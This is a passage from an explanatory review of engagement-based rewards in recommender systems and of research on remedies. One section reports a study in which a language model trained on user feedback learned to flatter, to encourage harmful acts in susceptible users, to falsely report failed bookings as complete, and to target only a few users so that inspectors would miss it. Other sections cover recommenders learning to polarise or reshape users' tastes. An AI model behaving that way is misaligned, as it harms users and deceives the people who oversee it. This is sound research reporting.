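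This is good evidence about a snapshot of one platform. The participants were paid crowdworkers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a survey is not much like scrolling. The newest-first list is also a demanding comparison, because it contains only accounts that the user chose to follow. (The algorithm had influenced some of those choices by putting the accounts in front of people.)

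Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. These were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, and they made readers happier.

But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Tweets hostile to the reader's own side became rarer, while tweets hostile to the other side stayed about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those they formed on Twitter's own selection. By the standard of user utility, this may not be a failure, since people got what they said they wanted. Any harm from hearing less of the other side falls partly on other people, and a reward based on one user's judgement doesn't measure that part.

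The result is tentative, because the third timeline had only about 20 tweets to draw on and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. Milli and colleagues also cite a Facebook study that found the opposite pattern for groups defined by race or religion, with engagement ranking showing people more of their own group and ranking by stated preferences showing them less.

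### Replies are a poor guide to what people value

The gap on political tweets may arise because people reply to things they object to. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American X users in autumn 2024. They asked each person how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the values in different sets of posts, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

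Posts from accounts that people followed matched those people's values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. For the posts that X's algorithm promoted from among these, the correlation was −0.15. Among Democrats, it was 0.41 for posts they reposted, 0.25 for posts they liked and −0.07 for posts they replied to. Among Republicans, it was 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06, respectively.

A reply is therefore the weakest of the three signals, yet in 2023 X weighted it 27 times as heavily as a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they object to, and the algorithm counts the replies in the posts' favour and shows people more such posts. That is plausible, but the study was observational. The evidence on personal reactions comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, as they did in the paper overall, there were only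 about 65. A mismatch of values also doesn't necessarily mean dislike, since somebody who ranks caring far above tradition may still enjoy a post about a village festival.

### Hiding toxic posts

For an experiment reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them. The extension treated text as toxic if software predicted that at least three in ten people would call it rude or disrespectful enough to drive somebody out of a discussion. It hid about 7% of the content the platforms would otherwise have shown.

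| Change per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | −0.4 minutes (not significant) | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Ads offered | −27% | −6% (weak evidence) | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | Not measured |

Likes and posts hardly changed. Toxic content seems to hold people's attention without getting many public endorsements, so a reward for clicks or dwell time would favour it more than a reward for likes would.

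The estimated drops on the three platforms add up to about 2.3 minutes a day, mostly offset by 1.8 more minutes on other social sites. The posts and comments of people who saw less toxicity also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

The experiment tested only user behaviour, since nobody changed the platforms' rankings or rewards. The platforms didn't adjust to the treatment either, and kept offering the treated group posts that were as toxic, on average, as those the control group saw.

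Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that the extension had no significant effect on people's well-being or on how much they would pay to keep it. But only a little over half of the participants answered the final survey, so the study could have missed a real effect. In a separate online experiment with 4,120 people, seeing more toxic posts made participants 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing for it. They also seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again. Posts that merely contained swearing didn't have that effect, and people found them more entertaining than the clean versions.

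Clicks can rise on posts that people would rather avoid, but the evidence that this makes readers worse off is suggestive at best. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues dropped the mention of welfare from the abstract of their May 2026 revision but kept the engagement results.

### How much use comes from poor self-control?

The two-system model treats part of a long session as time the user didn't want to spend. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated the size of that part through an experiment with more than 2,000 smartphone users. They changed the users' incentives and tools but not the apps, so this too was a study of behaviour.

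In one experiment, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over a limited period. This reduced use by 56 minutes a day, a figure that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues quote as a benchmark for their own much smaller effects. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming, meaning that using it today raises demand for it later.

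Other participants got a tool for limiting their own future screen time. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to set limits, because they could stop whenever they wanted to. Many participants did set them, and their screen time fell substantially.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of habit and temptation to the data to estimate the share of use that self-control problems cause, which neither result gives by itself. They calculated that people would use social media 31% less without the temptation. The evidence that a self-control problem exists comes from what people did in the experiment, but the 31% figure also depends on the model's assumptions.

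If the estimate is right, users would rather not have spent about 19 minutes of every hour logged. A reward based on time counts those minutes the same as the other 41. It's hard to say how much of this ranking causes, since people can also lose an evening to messages from friends or to a newest-first feed. The estimate is also an average, so the minutes that an engagement-trained system adds could be more or less compulsive than the rest. In a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues put the share at about one-third and recommended that governments consider measures to help people act on their own long-run preferences.

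### Replacing the algorithm with something simpler

Three large experiments replaced engagement ranking with a chronological or random feed. If the ranking served people badly, they might have been happier after the change, but none of the experiments provides strong evidence in favor of switching.

The largest and bluntest experiment, by Kalra (2025), involved 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. For a randomly chosen group, the app delivered posts at random instead of ranking them. This compares a personalised algorithm with no personalisation, so it does not show which reward the algorithm should have. In the random group, exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and overall use fell by 35%. Some of the drop in exposure may be because people used the app less, and the group shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw.

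The ranking very probably gave users something they valued, since hardly anyone would choose random videos over ones that suit their taste. But usage isn't the same as welfare, and people may have been glad to get back some of the lost time.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of those who switched said they used X no less than before, against 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

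Engagement rose for the first group, but neither switch had a significant effect on well-being. The two feeds overlapped, because people who had used the algorithm kept following accounts they had found through it, and posts from those accounts still appeared in their chronological feed. About 15% of participants also said they hadn't mostly used their assigned feed, which would shrink any measured effect.

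Gauthier and colleagues compare their findings with a study that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. Facebook and Instagram users who were given a chronological feed used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A chronological feed seems a weak remedy. It stops the ranking from favouring posts that provoke people, but it also discards what the ranking had correctly learned about users' interests.

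### Reranking feeds for other goals

A more targeted approach keeps the platform's selection of posts but changes the ranking of particular kinds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,256 X users in the weeks before the 2024 American election. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or contempt for democratic norms, and a browser extension moved them up or down for a week.

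Moving hostile posts down in people's X feeds shifted their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Milli and colleagues report that this didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts. So, at least on X, the hostile posts weren't needed to maintain those reactions.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, carried out a longer test on three platforms at once. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used Facebook, X and Reddit through an extension that sent each feed to the researchers' server. The server left the control group's feeds alone and applied one of five new ranking rules to everybody else's:

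- One rule moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected supporters of both parties to find valuable.
- The last added news from credible outlets, matched to the user's interests.

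Researchers chose all of these rules in advance. None was a reward that software learned to maximise.

Averaged over the five rules, hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-point narrowing on the 100-point scale. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. The rise on X may reflect its weights, which have mostly rewarded replies, likes and reposts and hardly rewarded time spent. It would be surprising if every platform already maximized time spent.

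Users reported slightly worse experiences under the new rules than under the platforms' own rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations. The news rule and the stereotype rule drove this, with drops of 0.068 and 0.064. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news can be depressing, that surprising political posts can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have pushed out ones people cared about. The rule that combined bridging posts with less outrage reduced hostility without a significant drop in experience, so reducing hostility need not make users' experience worse.

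The team found no effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence and knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds had extra news. The experiment covered only desktop browsers, and 3,739 people answered the last survey, so the team could have missed small effects, but large ones are unlikely.

These results show that replacing engagement with another goal doesn't automatically bring a reward closer to what users want. The five rules drew on expert judgement about what is good for society, and four of them aimed specifically at reducing polarisation. A ranking can reduce polarisation and still give its users a slightly worse experience.

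### What platforms learned from their own tests

Companies can change the signals their ranking uses and measure what happens, which outside researchers can't do. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) collected some of what companies have learned this way in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They spent a day with 18 experts, including staff from seven major platforms, working through 20 propositions about signals other than engagement. The main examples of these signals are surveys about a single item ("How interested are you in this post?") and controls such as a "show less" button.

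Milli and colleagues report that the group agreed that many platforms have trained models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. The group also agreed that the answers tend to correlate with integrity metrics, which companies use to track harmful content, and that using such surveys in ranking can improve retention.

The point about retention comes closest to a test of a different reward, and it suggests that ranking on engagement alone can leave a company worse off by its own standards. But "can improve" is a modest claim, and agreement among practitioners is weaker evidence than a published trial. People at a workshop may well remember successful launches better than failed ones. Retention is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since Allcott and colleagues' participants kept using something many of them wanted to restrict.

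Cunningham and colleagues believe that signals such as survey answers and "show less" presses have much unrealised potential, and that technical barriers, such as too little high-quality data, have kept platforms from realising it. Far fewer people give these signals than click, so engagement still dominates the ranking on most platforms.

### Little of this concerns menus, layouts or work software

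Nearly all of these experiments took place on social feeds, most of them in the United States and many during heated political periods. Feeds have an endless supply of posts by authors who compete for attention. Findings about hostile tweets therefore give little indication of how a click reward affects a toolbar, which has a few dozen commands, none of them written to compete for clicks.

In live tests on other kinds of interface, researchers rarely asked users whether the change had helped them. Neither Target, which tested carousels, nor LinkedIn, which tested notifications, reported doing so.

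The gap between engagement and what users want may well be smaller in work software, where people usually know which command they want. But an office worker who dislikes a rearranged dashboard often can't switch to a competitor, so the problem might never show up as a drop in use. A browser extension could rearrange web-based work software as easily as it reranks a feed, and researchers could compare users' ratings with their clicks.

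## Can an interface learn to change its users?

What an interface shows can change its users' tastes, although most of the theory so far treats those tastes as fixed and deals with how well an interface serves them. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system's own actions. If the reward covers later visits, and people with certain tastes click more, the best-scoring policy may be one that moves users towards those tastes, even if nobody at the company intends it.

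### A two-visit example

In this invented example, a video app shows one video per visit and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The user likes cooking and has no interest in poker, but seeing one poker video on the screen is enough to start one. (Real tastes move much more slowly.)

| | Chance of a click on cooking | Chance of a click on poker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the app has shown any poker | 50% | 20% |
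| After the app has shown poker once | 50% | 90% |

A contextual bandit compares the 50% chance of a click on cooking with the 20% chance on poker, so it shows cooking on both visits and averages 1.0 clicks. Except when it occasionally shows poker at random, it doesn't change the user's tastes. A learner that counts both visits equally shows poker instead, because showing it twice averages 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 clicks.

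With a discount factor $\gamma$, poker comes out ahead over two visits if

$$0.2 + 0.9\gamma > 0.5 + 0.5\gamma \;\Longrightarrow\; \gamma > 0.75$$

If the user returns indefinitely, the threshold drops to about 0.43, because the app loses 0.3 clicks once and gains 0.4 on every later visit. The news recommender with a discount factor of 0.4 would therefore keep recommending cooking, and the product recommender with 0.9 would switch to poker.

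The software can find this plan without a concept of taste. In its log, users who recently saw poker click more on their next visits, and the algorithm credits part of those clicks to the earlier showing.

### Short-sighted systems can shift users too

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that setting $\gamma$ to zero can fail to stop a system from learning to change its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. In a recommender, users may change their interests, or some kinds of user may leave. Either change can improve the system's score if the remaining tastes are easier to predict.

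One experiment tested short-sighted learners on a game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A learner with $\gamma = 0$ should never cooperate, and the plain learners almost never did.

The researchers then added population-based training, a tuning method that trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the method compared scores, copies that had been cooperating were benefiting from their own earlier moves, so cooperation often spread. The reward and the discount factor stayed the same.

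Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, went wrong in three of five runs without any such tuning. The agent mostly repeated its last move, so it mostly saw defection follow defection, which earns −0.5, and cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0. Its estimates mixed up the effects of the current and previous moves.

A company that runs several rankers for a month, each optimising only immediate reward, and keeps the one with the most engagement is doing something similar to population-based training. If the rankers change users in different ways, the comparison can favour the one whose changes raise engagement, even though none was optimised for long-term effects. This extrapolates from a toy game, but the selection step is common in practice.

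Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender. It represented users as sets of click probabilities, and its rules made a user's interest in a topic rise whenever the system put that topic at the top. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Because the rules guaranteed some drift, the experiment shows only that the training method can speed it up, not how fast real readers change.

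Their proposed fix, context swapping, rotates the learners between separate copies of the environment, so each learner's investments mostly benefit other learners. This removed most of the cooperation in the game but didn't work in the recommender.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a learner that does look ahead. They say a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't affect preferences. By this definition, the far-sighted video app tampers with its user, since it would show cooking if poker videos had no effect on taste.

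Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users: strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. Each user was defined by their probabilities of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts. The strong left user, for example, started at 40%, 10% and 10%. A Q-learning system made 30 recommendations per user, with a reward of 1 per click and a discount factor of 0.999. When a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts rose on average. The researchers based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

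The system learned a three-stage plan. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing posts for the rest of the session. Right-wing users got the same plan with left and right swapped, and the centrist, whose tastes the rule didn't affect, got mostly centrist posts.

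A hypothetical example shows why this increases clicks. The strong left user clicks on an average of 12 out of 30 left-wing posts. If the system first shows eight right-wing posts, and each raises the user's click rate on left-wing posts by 8% of its current value, that rate climbs from 40% to 74%. The session then gets about 17 clicks, although the first eight posts together get less than one.

A crude alternative policy chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards without a deliberate polarising stage. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their system kept learning the harmful plan even though a comparable one existed. The similar rewards also suggest that a platform might lose little by avoiding such plans. The study used only five artificial users and one assumed rule of polarisation, so it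 is good evidence that the algorithm can find this strategy but doesn't show how often real feeds use it.

### Measuring a shift before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict preference shifts before a recommender goes live. They trained a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current tastes, predicts the next choice from them, and repeats the process to simulate how tastes would develop under a new recommender.

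They simulated the users as well, because they needed to know users' true tastes to check the predictions. They adapted a model from economics in which people drift towards tastes that they expect to be easy to satisfy. They also made simulated users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users towards those tastes.

Their remedy adds two terms to the reward:

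$$\text{reward}_t = r_t(u_t) + r_t(u_0) + r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Here $r_t(u)$ is how engaging the chosen item is to a user with tastes $u$. The three versions of the user's tastes are the actual ones, the initial ones, and those the user would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, which stand in for natural change. A recommender that reshapes its users' tastes scores well on the first term and badly on the others.

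| Recommender | Actual tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Far-sighted with added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up with items that their earlier selves would have found worthless. Adding the two terms fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. The third recommender was trained on the sum, so its high sum is less informative than its engagement, which ended only 8% below the short-sighted recommender's while it stayed much closer to users' initial tastes.

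The predictions were less reliable than the remedy. When the team graded the far-sighted recommender with estimated tastes instead of true ones, its sum was 8.91 instead of 6.33. It still scored below the version with the added terms, but the estimates made it look considerably safer than it was.

### Language models and the most susceptible users

Chat assistants can also learn from users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and scored the conversations from 1 to 10. The team treated the top sixteenth as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the model to make responses like the praised ones more likely, and repeated the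 cycle with the updated model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted approval for gambling, drug use or violence. In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and the model claimed the booking had gone through. In conversations about whether to try something risky, the model left out the drawbacks, and more simulated users went ahead.

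Only the last case is close to a preference shift, because the model changed what users chose to do. In the others, it mostly flattered or deceived users whose preferences stayed the same.

The team made just 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The most important finding is that the model learned to recognise them from their background notes and encouraged them, while giving everybody else appropriate advice. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

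Hiding the clues didn't stop the model from targeting gameable users. In one version, half the users were gameable and both kinds of user opened with the same messages, so the model could tell them apart only from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. In another version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to use it.

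The defences worked only partly. In some runs, safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. They improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, which is harder to catch.

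The results held for other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but no real person took part in the training. Williams and colleagues also designed the tasks so that harmful answers would earn better ratings. They argue that only a few real users would need to rate harmful answers higher, which seems reasonable. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people, which makes the general worry more credible but doesn't show that a model targeted particular users.

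Later work suggests the same thing but leaves the same gap. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media, and found that better performance consistently came with more misaligned behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured changes in the beliefs and behaviour of real participants in the US, the UK and India. It tested whether models can manipulate people, but not whether rewarding engagement teaches models to do so.

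### Remedies

Shortening the horizon removes plans whose rewards come late, like the switch from cooking to poker. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a converse for a simple class of problems with one irreversible change of taste. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

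But a short horizon leaves out the later visits lost to clickbait. It also doesn't prevent manipulation that earns reward immediately. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps didn't clearly make the manipulation worse, perhaps because that training was unstable.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested adding terms to the training objective that directly penalise shifts in users' preferences. These terms keep the benefits of planning ahead but also discourage changes that users would welcome.

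Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest removing the incentive instead of penalising the result. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's tastes are an example. A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate part:

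$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{total reward from } a \text{, if tastes develop as they would under } \bar a\right]$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action. In the video app, let the default be cooking. The app then scores poker twice as 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, because it calculates the second visit as if the user had never seen poker. Cooking scores 1.0 and wins.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. A feed built this way would adapt to a user who discovered poker through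 a friend, but it would also exploit a poker habit that it had started by accident.

Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger's news simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but they didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some accidental drift, because showing an article always raised interest. Removing the incentive to change users therefore makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. To use path-specific objectives beyond a single step, designers also need a simulator or extra assumptions, because experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effects.

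### Which changes are legitimate?

Like the 2022 penalty, all three variants of the path-specific method need a baseline for how tastes would develop without the system's influence. Random recommendations are a doubtful baseline, since *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely. A menu has a more obvious baseline, the unchanged layout, but users have already formed habits around whatever layout the designer happened to choose.

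Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a perfect forecast of natural change wouldn't settle the matter. In their example, an app can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. His original self rates each showing at −100, but the first one converts him, and his converted self rates each showing at +100. From the third showing onwards, the ratings add up to a positive total. Bob's original self would want the app never to show him such material, even though his converted self would want it shown every time.

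They compare eight rules for deciding which of a user's selves should count. Three of them show the trade-off:

- Judging each moment by Bob's tastes at that moment favours converting him, if the horizon is long enough. This is roughly what a far-sighted engagement reward does.
- Judging everything by his initial tastes protects him if he starts out sceptical. If he starts out as a believer, the app should keep him one, and even win him back if he changes his mind.
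- Acting only when every possible version of Bob would prefer the result to no action guarantees that no version loses. Here it permits nothing but inaction.

All eight rules either allow undesirable influence in some cases or are too cautious to be much use. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a change people would welcome. Few people want to start language lessons, but many enjoy them once they have begun. If language lessons replaced poker in the video app, the click rates would stay the same, but the far-sighted policy would look like good teaching. Somebody has to judge which changes are acceptable, and they can't do that from the click log alone.

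This is a strong argument against a universal rule, but it's less of an obstacle in particular cases. For example, people who use a language app have asked it to change them, whereas news app users generally haven't asked to be made angrier.

### Do real interfaces do this?

Real interfaces can change users in this way only if recommendations can shift people's tastes and the system learns to shift them because doing so raises the reward.

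There is some evidence that recommendations affect what people choose later. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a six-week Spotify experiment by Liang and Willemsen that combined personalised playlists with nudges to explore new music. It left a residual change in listeners' profiles. In the feed experiments, a week of reranking slightly shifted feelings towards the other party. But researchers chose these interventions deliberately, and several longer experiments with feeds found tiny effects on attitudes or none. Political views seem unlikely to shift as much or as easily as in the simulations, though tastes in music or video may be easier to change.

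There is much less evidence that deployed systems exploit such effects. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. This is hard to measure partly because a lasting change in behaviour can come from a change in the software rather than in the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign for a social good led to a lasting rise in engagement. The paper attributes the rise to the recommender, which learned from what people did during the campaign and changed their feeds. The paper suggests that such campaigns can reveal tastes users already had.

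Someone who saw only the clicks could easily have mistaken that result for a change in users' preferences. A platform could test whether the recommender or its users had changed by deleting what the recommender learned during the campaign for a random half of the affected users. A return to their old level of engagement would mean that the recommender had changed, while continued high engagement would probably mean that the users had changed.

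## Does rewarding long-term return solve the problem?

Clickbait should do badly if the reward is retention. Somebody who feels tricked by a headline has already clicked on it, but can still decide not to open the app tomorrow. Nagging notifications should do badly too. Yan warns in *Push Notifications* that unwelcome messages lead people to switch notifications off or uninstall the app, and the company then permanently loses that way of reaching them.

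Suppose that half of the news app's readers normally come back the next day. A satisfying click raises a reader's chance of returning by 10 percentage points, and a disappointing one lowers it by 5. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.)

| Per 100 showings | Satisfied clicks | Disappointed clicks | Readers back the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: teasing headline | 2 | 8 | 49.80 |
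| B: useful article | 4.8 | 1.2 | 50.42 |
| C: autoplaying gallery | 1.2 | 2.8 | 49.98 |

A reward for next-day returns selects B. No set of non-negative weights on clicks and seconds could do that. Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model gives some support for rewarding returns, because in it the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. When users' alternatives vary, a retention reward would favor the calm feed over the sticky one.

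### LinkedIn: send now or wait

Notifications are a natural place to try this, because the harm from sending too many comes later. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes how LinkedIn handles messages that aren't urgent, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. These messages wait in a separate queue for each user. Every few hours the software takes the top-ranked one and either sends it or puts it back.

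LinkedIn's earlier system predicted the chance that the user would visit within a set time, with and without the notification. It sent the notification if

$$\frac{P(\text{visit} \mid \text{send}) - P(\text{visit} \mid \text{wait})}{P(\text{visit} \mid \text{wait})} > \tau$$

The division adjusts for how active the user already is. If a notification lifts an occasional visitor's chance from 10% to 12%, the score is 0.2. If it lifts a daily visitor's chance from 80% to 82%, the score is 0.025. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.1, the system would send it to the first person but not the second.

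With a threshold of zero, the software sends a notification whenever it makes a visit even slightly more likely. Yuan and colleagues expect this will almost surely annoy users and reduce their visits in the long run, because the formula includes the extra visit but not the accumulated irritation. With a higher threshold, the software saves some notifications for a better moment. But the prediction model couldn't learn the right threshold, so engineers had to find it through live tests, which typically took one to three weeks.

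The reinforcement learner that replaced this rule has the same two actions. Its state includes the number on the app's badge, the time of the user's last visit and how many notifications the user has received recently. It receives a reward if the user visits before the next decision, and its objective is to maximise the discounted total of these rewards.

An invented case shows why the discounting matters. Suppose a notification raises the chance of a visit before the next decision by 1 percentage point, but also wears down the user's patience and lowers the chance at every later decision by 0.02 points. The future loss is then

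$$0.02\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.02\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

This exceeds the immediate gain only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.98. The software therefore has to look roughly 50 decisions ahead, or just over eight days at one decision every four hours.

Yuan and colleagues used offline learning, in which the software trains on a stored log, because a half-trained policy experimenting on users could pester a lot of people. For one week, LinkedIn ran the old rule on a small share of its users but made some decisions at random, so that the log would contain both actions in similar situations.

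The software then estimated $Q(s,a)$, the discounted number of future visits to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each logged step, training moves the estimate towards this target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{old}}\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the observed reward and $s'$ is the next state. In this method, called double Q-learning, the current network picks the better next action, and an older copy of the network, $Q_{\text{old}}$, estimates its value. If one network did both, it would tend to pick an action whose value it overestimated, and the errors would build up.

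Offline training is still unreliable. In a simulation, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 policies on the same log with different settings, and only 38 outperformed the policy that produced the log. They therefore used the recorded probabilities to estimate each policy's performance before trying those with the best estimates on real users.

In a one-week live test against the threshold rule, visits rose by 0.30% while the number of notifications fell by 3.49%. The notifications' click-through rate rose by 4.53%, and users unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often. Most of the drop in unfollows came from sending fewer notifications, because unfollows per notification fell by only about 0.9%. Even so, more visits from fewer notifications is a good result, and LinkedIn adopted the system.

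The test can't show much about slow fatigue because both the training log and the live test covered a single week, less than the eight days needed in the invented case. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that measuring engagement over about a year would be costly.

LinkedIn's later system, which also rewards clicks and penalizes each notification sent, handles urgent messages too, such as news of a live video. If it decides not to send one of these, it can't send it later. Prabhakar and colleagues' most telling result came from the version that failed, the uncorrected learner that sent more notifications than the old rule. It reduced the number of people who visited at least once a week by 0.69%. Total visits didn't change significantly, so a team that tracked only total visits could have missed the loss. The failed version may also have chosen worse notifications, so the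 extra volume may not fully explain the loss.

### Instagram: would they have come anyway?

Instagram once decided whether to send its daily digest of stories by predicting how likely each person was to click on it, according to Meta's *Machine learning helps Instagram improve notifications* (2022). This can favour the wrong people, because somebody who opens Instagram every morning may well click on the digest but would have opened the app without it.

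Meta (2022) switched to estimating incremental impact, or how much a notification changes what a person does. Instagram then sent substantially fewer digests than under the click model, with no decline in engagement. This suggests that many of the old notifications had interrupted people without any benefit, even by the company's own measure.

Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a newer change that reduces repetition, using adjustable penalties to lower the ranking of notifications too similar to others in content, author or type. Daily volume fell significantly and the click-through rate rose. The rise is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, because dropping the notifications people were least likely to click raises the average even if nobody clicks more often.

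Facebook's notification software also tries to predict whether a person wants a notification. But Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists past clicks on similar notifications and the time since the person was last active among the signals for this prediction, so it is still based partly on engagement.

### Why return visits are hard to learn from

In the news app, B brings back 0.62 more readers per 100 showings than A. The app would need to show each about 100,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need to show each only about 700 times to detect the difference in click rates.

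Real retention changes even more slowly. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed 2 million infrequent users of a very large recommendation platform in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*. After five months, only about 2.3% had become frequent users. When measured over a longer period, users who became frequent took a median of 14 weeks to do so. By then a user has seen many recommendations, and nobody can tell which of them caused the change.

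People also come back, or stay away, for reasons unrelated to the interface, such as a holiday or a big news story. Prabhakar and colleagues reduced this noise by replacing the observed number of visits with the number a model predicted. Training on the predictions raised visits by 0.35% and cut notifications by 1.44% compared with training on observed visits. The predictions have their own errors, but here the reduction in noise outweighed them.

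### Kuaishou: rewarding a quick return

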